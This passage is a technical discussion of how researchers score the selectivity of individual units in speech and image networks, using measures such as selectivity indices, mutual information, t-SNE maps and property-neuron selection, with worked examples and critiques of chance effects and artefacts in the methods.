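$$I(H;S) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid s)}{p(h)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the frequency of phone $s$, and $p(h \mid s)$ is the probability of activation $h$ on that phone, usually after sorting the activations into a limited number of ranges. $I$ is measured in bits. It is zero if the activation has the same distribution for every phone, and it equals the entropy of the phone label if the activation always determines the phone.

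In the invented data that uncertainty is 1.43 bits. The version of the unit with exactly 0.8 on /s/ and 0.2 elsewhere has 0.57 bits of mutual information with the label, and the on-or-off version has 0.13. So the score reflects the scatter that the class selectivity index misses. (Any unit with these means and activations between 0 and 1 has at least 0.13 bits, because its activations can be converted into a random on-or-off signal with the same means, and the conversion can't add information.) Mutual information also depends on class frequency. With equal numbers of frames for all four sounds, the on-or-off version would have 0.21 bits.

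It can also rank units in the opposite order from selectivity. Take 1,000 frames of each sound and two new units, both without any scatter:

| Score | Activations 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 on silence, /n/, /aa/, /s/ | Activation 0.8 on /s/, 0 on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Normalised entropy, class means | 0.92 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 2.00 bits | 0.81 bits |

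The graded unit distinguishes all four sounds, so its mutual information is as high as it can be, but it looks rather unselective on both of the other scores. The pure /s/ unit does not distinguish between the other three sounds. With 40 equally common phones, a perfect detector for one of them would have only 0.17 bits of mutual information out of a possible 5.32. A unit with low mutual information can therefore still be a good detector of a single phone.

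High mutual information also doesn't make a unit easy to use. To recognise /n/ from the graded unit, a reader has to check that the activation is neither too low nor too high. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight and adds the result to others. No single weight can pick out a middle value, so the network would need several more units to do it.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort small images into ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. The networks with batch normalisation had less selective units, but those units had more mutual information with the class. Someone who measured only selectivity might have concluded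 that batch normalisation makes units less informative.

Unit scores also can't simply be summed or averaged to score a layer. Räsänen and colleagues measured mutual information between phones and single units in a network trained with phone labels. They also used the activations of each whole layer to classify frames by looking up the most similar ones. Deeper layers separated phones better, but the mutual information of their units clustered more tightly around small values, and fewer units were highly informative, so an average of unit scores would have missed the improvement. Räsänen and colleagues took the pattern to mean that the same units help represent many phones.

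### Highly selective units that respond to the wrong things

Work on images shows most clearly how much these differences matter in a real network. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied many scores to the same units of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that chooses among 1,000 categories. They recorded its activations on the 721,536 images it had classified correctly.

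Most of the units examined in the last hidden layer look specialized for one category under the class selectivity index, with 1,487 of 2,239 scoring above 0.9. Precision, a stricter score, is calculated by taking the 60 images that activate a unit most and finding the largest share that comes from one category. Only 14 units had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a category's images that activate a unit more than any image from another category does. The highest share for any unit was 0.08.

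Unit 1199, in an earlier layer, is not a reliable detector of monarch butterflies, although its index is 0.92 and 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. Those 59 are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 monarchs produce no activation at all.

The index is so high because the unit's activation is zero on about 597,000 images. Its average activation is 39.2 on monarchs, so an index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 on all other images. Even with an average that low, tens of thousands of those roughly 720,000 other images could activate the unit strongly. Likewise, a unit in a speech network that has zero activation on most frames could get a high index for /s/ and still be active on many frames of other sounds.

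Gale and colleagues also chose, for each unit, the threshold that gives the largest gap between the share of a category's images above it and the share of all other images above it. The best unit, again for monarchs, had a gap of 0.91. They report that over 99 per cent of the images above its threshold were not monarchs, but the figure seems slightly lower based on their own counts. With a gap of 0.91, at most 9 per cent of the other images can be above the threshold. That is about 65,000 images against 1,241 monarchs, so at most about 98 per cent of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

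Much of this poor result is due to the class-frequency problem again, because only one image in 581 is a monarch. If 95 per cent of monarchs and 4 per cent of other images were above the threshold, 96 per cent of the images above it would not be monarchs. In a collection that was half monarchs, that figure would be about 4 per cent for the same unit and threshold. The comparison with the highest-scoring wrong image also depends on the size of the collection, since a single odd picture among 720,000 is enough to ruin the result.

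The evidence against calling the unit a "monarch detector" is therefore stronger than the evidence against it having any useful relation to monarchs. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology, and suggest that this unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. They used only correctly classified images, but this probably makes the units look like better detectors, if anything, so it doesn't weaken their case.

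The category a unit appears to respond to most can even depend on the score used. For unit 183 in the last convolutional layer, the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor", while the image with the highest activation showed a flat-coated retriever. People saw dogs in artificial images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Two studies that each reported only one of these results could confidently give the unit different labels.

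### Whether a score could be due to chance

The class selectivity index can't be negative (for activations of zero or more), because it compares the class with the highest mean to the others. Even a unit with no relation to phones will therefore get a positive score from a finite amount of data. For example, a unit might be on for a random 20 per cent of frames. With 40 phones and ten frames of each, one of the phones will typically have the unit on for about five of its frames, which gives an index of about 0.44. With 1,000 frames of each phone, the index falls to about 0.07. Entropy and mutual information have the same bias, so they also make units look more sensitive than they are, especially when some phones are rare.

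A permutation test shows how high a score can get by chance with the data at hand. Researchers calculate the real score, shuffle the labels so that any relation to the activations disappears, and calculate the score again. They repeat the shuffle many times. If $N$ is the number of shuffles and $k$ is the number that gave a score at least as extreme as the real one, the probability of such a score by chance is estimated as

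$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, $p$ is 0.005. The method works for any score, including those with no convenient statistical theory, and automatically accounts for unequal class sizes. Under the summed version of Sim's formula, the unit with constant activation would get the same entropy of 0.71 after every shuffle, so the test would show that its score is not evidence of sensitivity.

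It is better to shuffle labels between whole sounds, keeping all the frames of a sound together, than to shuffle them frame by frame. Neighbouring frames of speech are very similar, so the eleven frames of one /s/ are far from eleven independent observations. At that length, the 1,000 /s/ frames in the invented data would come from only about 90 spoken sounds. Shuffling frame by frame ignores this and makes chance scores look lower than they are, so too many units pass the test. An attribute such as gender belongs to the speaker, so its labels should be shuffled between speakers, of whom TIMIT has only 630 despite its hundreds of thousands of frames.

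Testing many units also produces false positives. The recogniser that Sim studied has 14,336 hidden units. If none of them had any relation to /s/, about 143 would still pass a test at $p < 0.01$. The phoneme selectivity index requires 528 tests per unit, one for each pair of its 33 phonemes, so a unit that responds equally to all phonemes would still show about five false differences at the same threshold. One solution is to record the highest score that any unit gets in each shuffle, and to accept only units whose real scores exceed, for example, 99 per cent of these maxima.

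Reporting the highest scores in a sample exaggerates how sensitive those units are, because the scores are partly due to chance and will tend to drop on new recordings. To avoid this, researchers can choose the units and their preferred phones on one half of the data, then report the scores for those same phones on the held-out half. The random unit above might be chosen for /k/ with an index of 0.44, but on new data its activity on /k/ would on average be no higher than on other phones. The two halves should contain different speakers, because otherwise a unit that responds only to one person's /s/ could appear to respond to /s/ in general.

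Using recordings that the network never encountered in training is a separate precaution, which shows whether a unit's response extends beyond the training examples. Räsänen and colleagues took their main scores from test recordings, then repeated the analysis on the training recordings and found no qualitative difference. Neither precaution replaces the other, since a researcher can just as easily pick units that score high by chance from test recordings.

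A unit can pass all of these tests without having learned anything about phones. The energy in different frequency bands already differs between /s/ and /aa/, so a unit with random weights will often respond differently to them, and the difference will hold up under shuffling and on new speakers. Scoring an untrained network of the same design provides a check. *Analyzing analytical methods* notes that several earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks, including one by Nagamine and colleagues, did not report phoneme classification results for untrained networks. Without that comparison, a high score shows that a unit responds differently to different phones, but not how much of the difference is due to training.

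## Mapping every unit of a speech recogniser

Sim's analysis gives a share of activation for each pairing of 14,336 hidden units with 40 phones, more than half a million numbers in all. Researchers look for patterns by placing the units on a map, averaging the numbers within each layer or sorting the units into clusters. These methods all discard most of the numbers, so some of the patterns may come from the method.

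### Sim's map of the units

Sim calls his method SCAN, short for Sensitivity-Characterised Activity Neurogram. He trained the acoustic model on Aurora 4, a collection of speech in seven noise conditions (one of them clean) and two channel conditions. The training set has 7,137 utterances, or about 15 hours. The model's word error rate on the test set was 12.5 per cent. The paper's text gives 2,048 units per layer, but its graph of entropies shows 1,024, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The graph may come from a smaller network, so proportions read from it may not apply to the mapped network.

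The method works as follows:

1. Run labelled speech through the network and record every unit's activation on every frame.
2. Calculate each unit's activity vector, the list of its 40 shares.
3. Use t-SNE, a program that arranges items so that similar ones are close together, to give each unit a position in two dimensions.
4. Join neighbouring units into a mesh of triangles. (Delaunay triangulation, the usual procedure, chooses triangles so that no unit lies inside the circle through another three that form a triangle.)
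5. Mark the region of the map where units respond most to each phone.
6. For any single frame, colour each unit by its activation and blend the colours across the triangles.

On a frame of silence, the brightest units are at the top left, in the silence region. On frames of /v/, /p/ and /ey/ (the vowel in "day"), they are at the top, the top right and the bottom left. In a series of maps 50 milliseconds apart, the bright area moves from the silence region to the bottom right as silence changes to /aa/.

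The match between bright areas and labelled regions is largely a result of the method, because t-SNE placed the units according to their activations on each phone. The match does suggest that single frames resemble the averages, though they need not. For example, a unit that is fully on for a tenth of silence frames and off for all other frames belongs in the silence region but would be dark on most silence frames. A handful of example frames can't show how common such units are.

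Activity vectors have the same 40 entries in every layer, so all seven layers fit on one map, and units from a second network could be added. The first layer's units are spread fairly evenly over most of the map. In the third layer, many units cluster in the region for /th/. A graph of entropies alone would show changes in selectivity, but not this shift towards a particular phone.

### What distance and size mean on the map

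Let $a_i$ be the activity vector of unit $i$ and $y_i$ its position on the map. In its standard form, t-SNE turns distances into similarities, one set for the vectors and another for the positions:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert a_i-a_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

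The mapping method averages $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$ and rescales them to get $p_{ij}$, then adjusts the units' positions to minimise $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum increases sharply when two similar units are far apart, but only slightly when two dissimilar units are close together. The map therefore shows which units are neighbours more reliably than it shows how far apart the others are. Its orientation is arbitrary, so the position of silence at the top left has no meaning.

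If 40 units each respond to a different phone, a flat t-SNE map has to misrepresent most of the distances between them. The activity vectors of any two such units are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, so a unit for /s/ alone is as far from a unit for /z/ alone as from a unit for /aa/ alone. On a flat surface, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Some similar phones, such as /eh/ (the vowel in "bed") and /ay/ (the vowel in "my"), do have neighbouring regions, probably because some units respond to both.

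A completely unselective unit, with a share of 1/40 for every phone, is about 0.99 from each of the single-phone units, so it is closer to each of them than they are to one another. This fits Sim's observation that sensitive units tend to be at the edge of the map and insensitive ones towards the middle.

He also suggests that phones with larger regions may be harder to classify and so need more units. But a region's area is an unreliable guide to how many units it contains, because t-SNE tends to spread out dense clusters and compress sparse ones. It does this because the width $\sigma_i$ is set separately for each unit, to give each roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, warn that neither the sizes of clusters nor the distances between them in their own t-SNE plot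 directly reflect the original space. Directly counting the units whose largest share is for a given phone would be more accurate.

Bai and colleagues also made one plot without t-SNE. They trained a network to recognise 49 phones with a hidden layer of only two units, whose activations served directly as coordinates. Each point is a frame of speech, rather than a unit as on the SCAN map. Vowels were in the upper left, nasals in the upper right, strong fricatives such as /s/ in the lower left and silence in the lower right. Distances on this plot are real differences in activation, but the network is different from one with hundreds of units in every layer. The axes still had no single meaning, since the vowels were arranged much as in a phonetician's chart of tongue positions, while the horizontal order of the plosives followed where the speaker blocks the air.

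Smoothing can also make regions look tidier than they are. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) describes a network whose units have positions on a grid. The responses to a phoneme didn't change smoothly across the grid when plotted directly, so the paper averages them over three-by-three squares of units to produce a clearer map. SCAN similarly blends colours across its triangles, which fills the space between units with activity that no unit has.

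A simple check on any t-SNE map is to rerun t-SNE from other random starting positions and with other neighbourhood sizes, and trust only the patterns that recur. Another is to find each unit's ten nearest neighbours among the original vectors and count how many are still among its ten nearest on the map.

### Four trends across the layers

To compare layers, Sim averages the shares of all the units in a layer:

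$$\tilde a^{(l)}(s) = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} a_i^{(l)}(s)$$

where $N_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. He found four trends from the first layer to the last.

| Phones | Trend in the average share |
|---|---|
| Silence | starts low and rises quickly |
| /p/, /f/, /th/, /n/, /k/, /m/, /v/, /ng/, /b/ | roughly level |
| /t/, /dh/, /d/, /s/, /z/, /hh/, /ah/, /w/, /er/, /ow/, /uw/, /ih/, /g/, /r/, /uh/ | falls |
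| /l/, /ch/, /aa/, /ae/, /ao/, /iy/, /aw/, /eh/, /sh/, /jh/, /oy/, /ay/, /y/, /zh/, /ey/ | falls more steeply |

Sim concludes that the network learns to classify vowels in its early layers, then fricatives, nasals and stops, and finally concentrates on silence and background noise. He suggests that vowels come first because their stable structure makes them easier to recognise in noise.

The table only partly supports this. All 15 vowels are in the two falling groups, but so are 15 other phones, including half of the stops and six of the nine fricatives. The nasals are the only class entirely in the level group.

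The falling trends may also be partly due to how the shares are calculated. Each unit's shares sum to one, so the layer averages do too, and when the share for silence rises, the combined share for the other phones must fall. If silence rises from 3 per cent in the first layer to 22 per cent in the last, the average for the other 39 phones falls from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent, even when the units' relative responses to those phones do not change. Recalculating the shares without silence would show which declines remain.

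These are averages of shares, although the paper describes them as average activations. A unit with an activation of 0.8 on silence and 0.04 on everything else has the same class-mean shares as one with 0.002 on silence and 0.0001 on everything else, although the second is almost always off. The layer average gives the two units equal weight. It also doesn't distinguish between a few units responding to silence alone and many units responding to it a little. Sim addresses this second problem by sorting the units of each layer by their share for one phone and plotting the whole distribution. Many units have high shares for silence, with more of them in the deeper layers. For vowels, more units have high shares in the first layer, and many in the deeper layers have very low shares.

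Even a real decline in activity would not show that the network had finished classifying vowels early. In a network without shortcuts between layers, all the information about the vowel that reaches the output layer must pass through the last hidden layer. Fewer units might carry that information, perhaps more efficiently. A researcher could find out where a phone becomes easy to identify by training a probe on each layer and comparing the probes' accuracy for that phone.

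### Do harder sounds need more units?

Silence has by far the largest average share across the network. Sim takes this to mean that the network devotes many units to recognising silence, and more generally that some phones need more active units than others for good classification. He mentions that silence frames are more numerous and contain many kinds of noise. Neither fact means that silence is hard to recognise. Several explanations could account for the large share, and they lead to different predictions.

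| Possible reason for a large share | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The formula adds up activations over more frames | The share shrinks when class means replace sums |
| The network saw more frames of the phone in training | The share shrinks after retraining on equal numbers of frames |
| Units respond to loudness | Loud and quiet frames of the same phone have different shares |
| The phone occurs with many kinds of noise | The share shrinks in a network trained on clean speech alone |
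| The phone is hard to recognise | Among phones alike in the other respects, shares rise with error rates |

The first check takes the least work because it needs only the activations that Sim had already recorded. The last needs an error rate for every phone, which the paper doesn't compare with the shares.

Loudness may also explain some of the layer trends. The level group contains the quiet fricatives /f/, /v/ and /th/, while the strong ones (/s/, /z/, /sh/ and /zh/) are all in the falling groups. In a noisy recording, a quiet /f/ and silence may both be mostly background noise. Units that respond to noise would then respond to both, and as more of these units appear in the deeper layers, they would help keep the share for /f/ from falling. Difficulty predicts a similar pattern, since noise hides quiet sounds most easily. Comparing loud and quiet examples of /f/ at the same noise level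 would show whether activity follows loudness, but these examples would probably differ in difficulty as well. Separating loudness from difficulty would also require comparing equally loud examples, some of which the network recognises better than others.

*On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2016) provides better evidence that deep layers deal with difficult sounds. It studies how far each layer's responses depart from a linear function. According to slides by Mesgarani, this was measured by fitting a linear regression to the transformation and treating whatever the regression couldn't predict as the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part grew with depth and affected some sounds more than others. Early layers dealt with examples that were easy to tell apart, and deeper layers worked mainly on the hard ones.

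The slides compare examples of /p/, /t/ and /k/ that are easy to separate with examples that are hard to separate. The network progressively stretches the space between the hard ones. Because both sets contain the same phonemes, the difference can't simply come from one phoneme having more frames than another. This supports the idea that depth helps with hard sounds, but Nagamine and colleagues measured how the network transforms the sounds, not how many units respond to them. A network could separate two hard sounds with a large change in a few units.

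### Phonetic features from the first layer onwards

In 2015, Nagamine and colleagues grouped units by similarity instead of placing them on a map. For each unit in their five-layer network, they listed its phoneme selectivity index for every phoneme. They then grouped the units, and separately the phonemes, using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items into larger groups. Units in the first hidden layer were already selective for particular manners and places of articulation, and this selectivity became more explicit with depth. In examples from Mesgarani's slides, one unit responded to sounds in which the speaker closes off the air completely, whether voiced or not, another only to the unvoiced ones (/ch/, /k/, /p/ and /t/), and a third to sounds made with the lips (/f/, /v/, /b/, /p/ and /m/).

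Units that prefer the same phoneme can differ in which versions of it they respond to. To study this, Nagamine and colleagues took all the units selective for a phoneme and clustered the spoken examples by the responses they produced. They compared two clusters of /t/ in the first hidden layer: in one, an /s/ or similar sound usually came before the /t/, and in the other it didn't. The three /t/ units described earlier also had different wider preferences. Unit 83 preferred high-frequency consonants made with the tongue behind the upper teeth, unit 135 preferred high-frequency stops, and unit 65 responded to "sh"-like sounds as well as /t/. Calling them all "/t/ units" hides these differences, which may be how the network copes with a phoneme that sounds different in different contexts. (Unit 83, the one that also responded to a preceding /s/, may simply be picking up the part of it that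 falls within the input window.)

Pellegrini and Mouysset found similar groupings in a French recogniser of a different type. It begins with two convolutional layers, in which each unit applies a small filter at many positions in the input to produce a grid of activations, called an activation map. They trained it on 100 hours of newspaper text read by 120 speakers, and its phone error rate on held-out speech was 26.7 per cent. They clustered speech samples by the activations each sample produced, rather than clustering units, and allowed one cluster for each of the 33 phones. The F-measure, which combines how pure each cluster is with how much of its phone it captures, rose from 34 per cent in the first convolutional layer to 74 per cent in the last hidden layer.

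The raw input already scored between 30 and 40 per cent, so the first layer had hardly improved on it. Training may likewise have contributed little to the first-layer selectivity in the 2015 study. The 74 per cent figure is probably too high for ordinary speech, because the test used only correctly classified samples, and layers close to the output are especially likely to separate those well.

When Pellegrini and Mouysset used a criterion to choose the number of clusters, spectral clustering produced seven, most of which made phonetic sense. One contained 92 per cent of the nasal consonants and another contained 68 per cent of the plosives, but the French /R/ and /l/ were scattered over several clusters. K-means, a different clustering method, produced 17 clusters and split the plosives across three, so there is no single correct number of categories in the data. One of the 32 activation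 maps in the first layer changed with the first formant of a vowel (a resonance that rises as the mouth opens) but hardly with the second. "Sensitive to mouth opening" therefore describes this filter better than a list of the vowels it responds to.

### Whether the labels create the categories

All of these networks learned from phone labels or similar targets, so it isn't very surprising that their units became selective for phones. Räsänen and colleagues tested what happens without labels by repeating the 2015 analysis on a network trained with phone labels and on two kinds of network that learned from audio alone. One was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through the hidden layers. The other was a deep belief network, which learns a statistical model of the input one layer at a time. Most versions had a narrow middle layer that forced the network to compress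 the speech, in the hope that phone identity would be a compact way to describe it.

In the network trained with labels, phones became easier to identify with depth, by up to 11 per cent, and the speaker's gender had less influence on the activations. The other networks did not show this pattern. With 256 units in every layer, phone classification from the autoencoder's activations was 64.0 per cent correct in the first layer and 64.6 per cent in the fifth. In the deep belief network, it fell from 62.0 to 54.6 per cent. Gender classification from the same autoencoder stayed at about 85 per cent, so the activations still depended on the speaker's gender. Shorter input windows and recordings of a single speaker made no qualitative difference.

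These results make the training targets a likely cause of the increase in phone selectivity, at least in networks of this design, but they don't rule out learning phones from audio alone. Shain and Elsner (2019), in *Measuring the Perceptual Availability of Phonological Features During Language Acquisition*, trained autoencoders with binary units on English and Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa, and obtained clusters that partly matched phonemic categories. In *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding*, phoneme selectivity emerged in a model that represents sounds with only a few active units at a time. Selectivity depended on the number of layers as well as the stretch of sound that reached each unit, since it was weaker when one layer covered the same stretch that two had covered.

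Later self-supervised models weaken the general conclusion further. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* compares the layers of several speech networks with recordings from the auditory system, from the nerve to the cortex. Networks trained without labels predicted the neural activity at least as well as those trained with them, and the deeper layers matched the higher auditory cortex best. The negative result of 2016 therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the learning task. (A good match with the cortex still doesn't establish that any particular unit is selective for a phone.)

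The choice of training target also affects what a network learns. *A tale of two lexica* trained one network to map spoken words to descriptions of their sounds and another to map them to descriptions of their meanings. The two networks identified words equally well, but articulatory features could be decoded from the first and semantic features from the second. Examining only the second network's response to phones would miss much of what it had learned.

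### From active units to the function they compute

A map of activations leaves out what the network does with them. Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017), in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, connect the two by writing the exact function that a network applies to each input as a linear transformation. The idea is easiest to follow with ReLU units. For a particular input $x$, let $D_1(x)$ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit in the first hidden layer and zeros everywhere else, and let $D_2(x)$ be the same for the second. Ignoring added constants, a network with two hidden layers and a linear output computes

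$$y = W_3\,D_2(x)\,W_2\,D_1(x)\,W_1\,x = M(x)\,x$$

$M(x)$ is a single matrix whose entries show how much each input number contributes to each output. A different input may activate different units and so have a different matrix. With sigmoid units, the ratio of each unit's activation to its weighted sum can replace the 1 or 0.

Suppose that an invented network detects /t/ from two numbers between 0 and 1: the energy $b$ in the burst and the energy $p$ just before it. It has two hidden units, and its score for /t/ is their sum:

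$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 2p), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + 2p - 2)$$

For a /t/ after a pause, with $b=1$ and $p=0$, only the first unit is active and the score is $b-2p$. For a /t/ after /s/, with $b=1$ and $p=1$, only the second unit is active and the score is $b+2p-2$. Both examples score 1, and both units would be labelled "/t/". But $p$, the energy before the burst, has a weight of −2 in the first function and +2 in the second. Averaging over both kinds of /t/ would give it a weight of zero, as if the earlier sound made no difference.

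Nagamine and Mesgarani report that their networks formed prototypical functions to account for the variation within each class. In a talk the same year, *Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models*, Nagamine (2017) described these functions as templates that explicitly model the variations. This would explain why units that prefer the same phoneme respond to different examples of it, since together they would determine which template applies. The explanation is fuller than one based on sensitivity because it includes the weights that lead to the output. It is also much longer, with potentially a different matrix for every frame. Researchers have to group the matrices into a manageable number of templates to make it readable, and those groups need the same checks as any other clusters.

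### Activation profiles weighted by relevance

A simpler way to account for the network's output is to give less weight to units that barely affect it. Krug and Stober (2020) did this in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* for an 11-layer convolutional network that turns English speech into letters. They adapted the method from brain research, where scientists average many recordings aligned to the same event to remove variation unrelated to it.

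For each example and layer, Krug and Stober find the moment when the activation multiplied by the size of the gradient is greatest. The gradient here is the response of the predicted letter's output to small changes in the hidden activations. They centre the recording on that moment, average the activations over all examples of a group, such as the phoneme /t/, and subtract the average over the whole data set. Finally, they multiply by the group's averaged gradients, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ is the time relative to the central moment, the profile of unit $n$ for group $g$ is

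$$P_g(n,\tau) = m_g(n,\tau)\,\big(\bar h_g(n,\tau) - \bar h(n,\tau)\big)$$

where $m_g$ is the scaled gradient. A unit that averages 0.9 on /s/ and 0.2 overall gets a value of 0 if its gradient is zero. A unit that averages 0.5 on /s/ and 0.3 overall, with a scaled gradient of 0.8, gets 0.16. Ranking by activation alone would put the first unit ahead.

The profile depends on whether it uses gradients of the output probabilities or of the scores before they become probabilities. The invented unit 17 raises every score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it would appear in a profile based on the scores but not in one based on the probabilities. In either case, a gradient describes only small changes, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of switching the unit off completely.

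At the input, the profiles match known acoustics well. Those for /aa/ and /ae/ (the vowel in "cat") share a band of energy near 700 Hz but differ in a second band, which is at about 1,200 Hz for /aa/ and 1,900 Hz for /ae/. Krug and Stober took the five units in the second layer with the strongest profiles for /ae/ and generated an input to activate them together. It had high energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, as expected. In every layer the profiles faded to zero away from the central moment, which suggests that the network didn't use all of the audio it was given.

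To measure how distinct phonemes were in each layer, Krug and Stober clustered the profiles and calculated silhouette scores, which are higher when items are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. The scores for phonemes fell from the input to the fifth layer and were highest in the ninth. But the clusters in the ninth layer were large and didn't correspond to phonetic categories. Those categories became recognisable only from the tenth layer on, where the score was lower. The last two layers have many more units than the others, and Krug and Stober suspect that this alone changed the distances enough to lower the score. In the deeper layers, phonemes formed clearer clusters than letters did, although the network had learned to produce letters.

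## Selecting the units for one attribute

A map of a network shows what each unit responds to, but someone who wants to edit or shrink the network usually needs a list of the units that respond to one attribute, such as the speaker's gender. Every method for producing that list needs a cutoff for which units to include, and some methods would list units even for a network that has learned nothing.

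### Property neurons

Lin and colleagues call the units for an attribute its property neurons. For gender, their procedure is:

1. Mark the top 1 per cent of the layer's units as active in each frame.
2. For each phone, calculate how often each unit is active, separately for women and men. A unit therefore has one probability for a woman's /s/ and another for a man's.
3. Let the unit pass for a phone if this probability is above 1 per cent, which is the average for the layer.
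4. Put the unit in the female set if it passes for at least 80 per cent of the phones spoken by women, and in the male set if it does so for men.
5. Remove any unit that is in both sets.
6. Combine what is left of the two sets.

If $N_g$ is the set of units that pass for group $g$, the last two steps are

$$G_g = N_g \setminus \bigcup_{g' \neq g} N_{g'}, \qquad P = \bigcup_g G_g$$

where $G_g$ contains the units specific to one group and $P$ contains the property neurons. The 80 per cent rule keeps out units that respond only to, say, a woman's /s/. With 39 phones, a unit has to pass for 32 of them.

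For phones, the groups are vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants. A unit that responds to voicing would qualify for both vowels and voiced consonants, so step 5 would remove it. Similarly, a unit that is active at medium and high pitch but not at low pitch can't be selected as a pitch unit. The method therefore misses units that prefer a combination of groups, even when that preference is clear.

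Before selecting any units, Lin and colleagues used silhouette scores to check how well the patterns of active units separated the groups. In MelHuBERT, the phone classes formed good clusters in every layer, with the best in the eighth. Gender and pitch formed tight clusters only in the first two layers and the last. When the models were compared using each one's best layer, HuBERT and WavLM also had clusters for all three attributes, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low for gender and pitch. Further training on phone recognition hardly changed MelHuBERT's phone clusters, while training it to identify speakers made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter.

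The number of property neurons mostly follows the same pattern, with few gender or pitch units in MelHuBERT's middle layers. The early layers have many more property neurons than the last layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the information is harder to access in the early layers and so takes more units. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that gender and pitch form tight clusters in the first two layers.

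In the first layer, gender and pitch share more units than other pairs of attributes, as expected, since women's voices are usually higher. A unit that responds only to pitch above 180 Hz would be active mainly on women's speech and could get both labels. The property neurons for phones, gender and pitch together number far fewer than the layer's 3,072 units.

### How many units would pass by luck

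Suppose that no unit in the layer has any preference and that each is active in a random 1 per cent of frames. If a phone has 200 independent frames, a unit passes for that phone if it is active in at least three of them. This has probability 0.32, so about 990 of the 3,072 units would pass for any one such phone.

Requiring a unit to pass for 12 of the 15 vowels lowers the probability that it passes by chance to about 0.0002, and the expected number of units that do so to less than one. For the nine unvoiced consonants, where a unit must pass for eight, the expected number is about two.

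| Frames per vowel | Units expected to pass for 12 of 15 vowels by luck |
|---|---|
| 200 independent frames | 0.6 |
| 200 frames, in 50 blocks of four identical frames | 5 |
| An unlimited number of independent frames | 54 |

The second row shows the effect of similarity between neighbouring frames. At one frame every 20 milliseconds, 200 frames come from only about 50 spoken sounds. If a unit stays active or inactive throughout each sound, it needs to be active on only one of the 50 to pass, and the probability of passing for one vowel rises to 0.39.

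Unusually, more data doesn't reduce the errors in the last row, because the threshold is exactly the rate at which these units are active anyway. With more frames, a unit's measured rate gets closer to 1 per cent but is still about equally likely to be just above or just below it. A threshold of 1.5 per cent would not have this problem.

Luck can also affect several vowels at once. If a unit happens to respond to one talkative speaker, it may pass for all 15 vowels because of that speaker alone. In the extreme case where a unit passes for either all the vowels or none, the 80 per cent rule doesn't reduce the number of lucky units, and the expected number returns to 990. Similarity between units doesn't change the expected number, but similar units tend to pass together, so a layer could easily have 20 lucky units when the average is one.

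Removing the shared units can itself cause errors. For example, a unit that is active in 2 per cent of frames regardless of the sound should pass the selection test for all three phone classes and then be removed. But with 200 independent frames per phone, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing for exactly one class, in which case it would be labelled a "vowel unit" or a "consonant unit" despite having no preference. More data corrects this error.

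Lin and colleagues don't report how many units their procedure would select by chance. The simplest way to find out is to shuffle the labels (between speakers, for gender) and rerun all six steps. Their experiments with removing units suggest that at least the gender sets are not mostly due to chance.

### From two genders to many speakers

The procedure works less well as the number of groups increases. Suppose a unit responds to a quality of voice that one speaker in ten has. If there are two speakers, the unit has an 18 per cent chance of responding to exactly one of them. With 100 speakers, the chance is 0.03 per cent, so step 5 would remove nearly every such unit.

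The 2025 extension to speaker information, *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, avoids this by sorting recordings into two clusters by their i-vectors, which are numerical summaries of the voice that need no speaker labels. One cluster was 97 per cent male and the other 90 per cent female, so the "speaker" units it finds are probably largely gender units again.

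It also replaces the phone labels with three clusters of similar frames, based on MelHuBERT's ninth layer. One consists mainly of vowels, another of vowels and voiced consonants, and the third of voiced and unvoiced consonants. A unit counts for a voice cluster only if it passes in all three sound clusters. With 39 or 100 sound clusters, the paper found few units outside the first and last layers.

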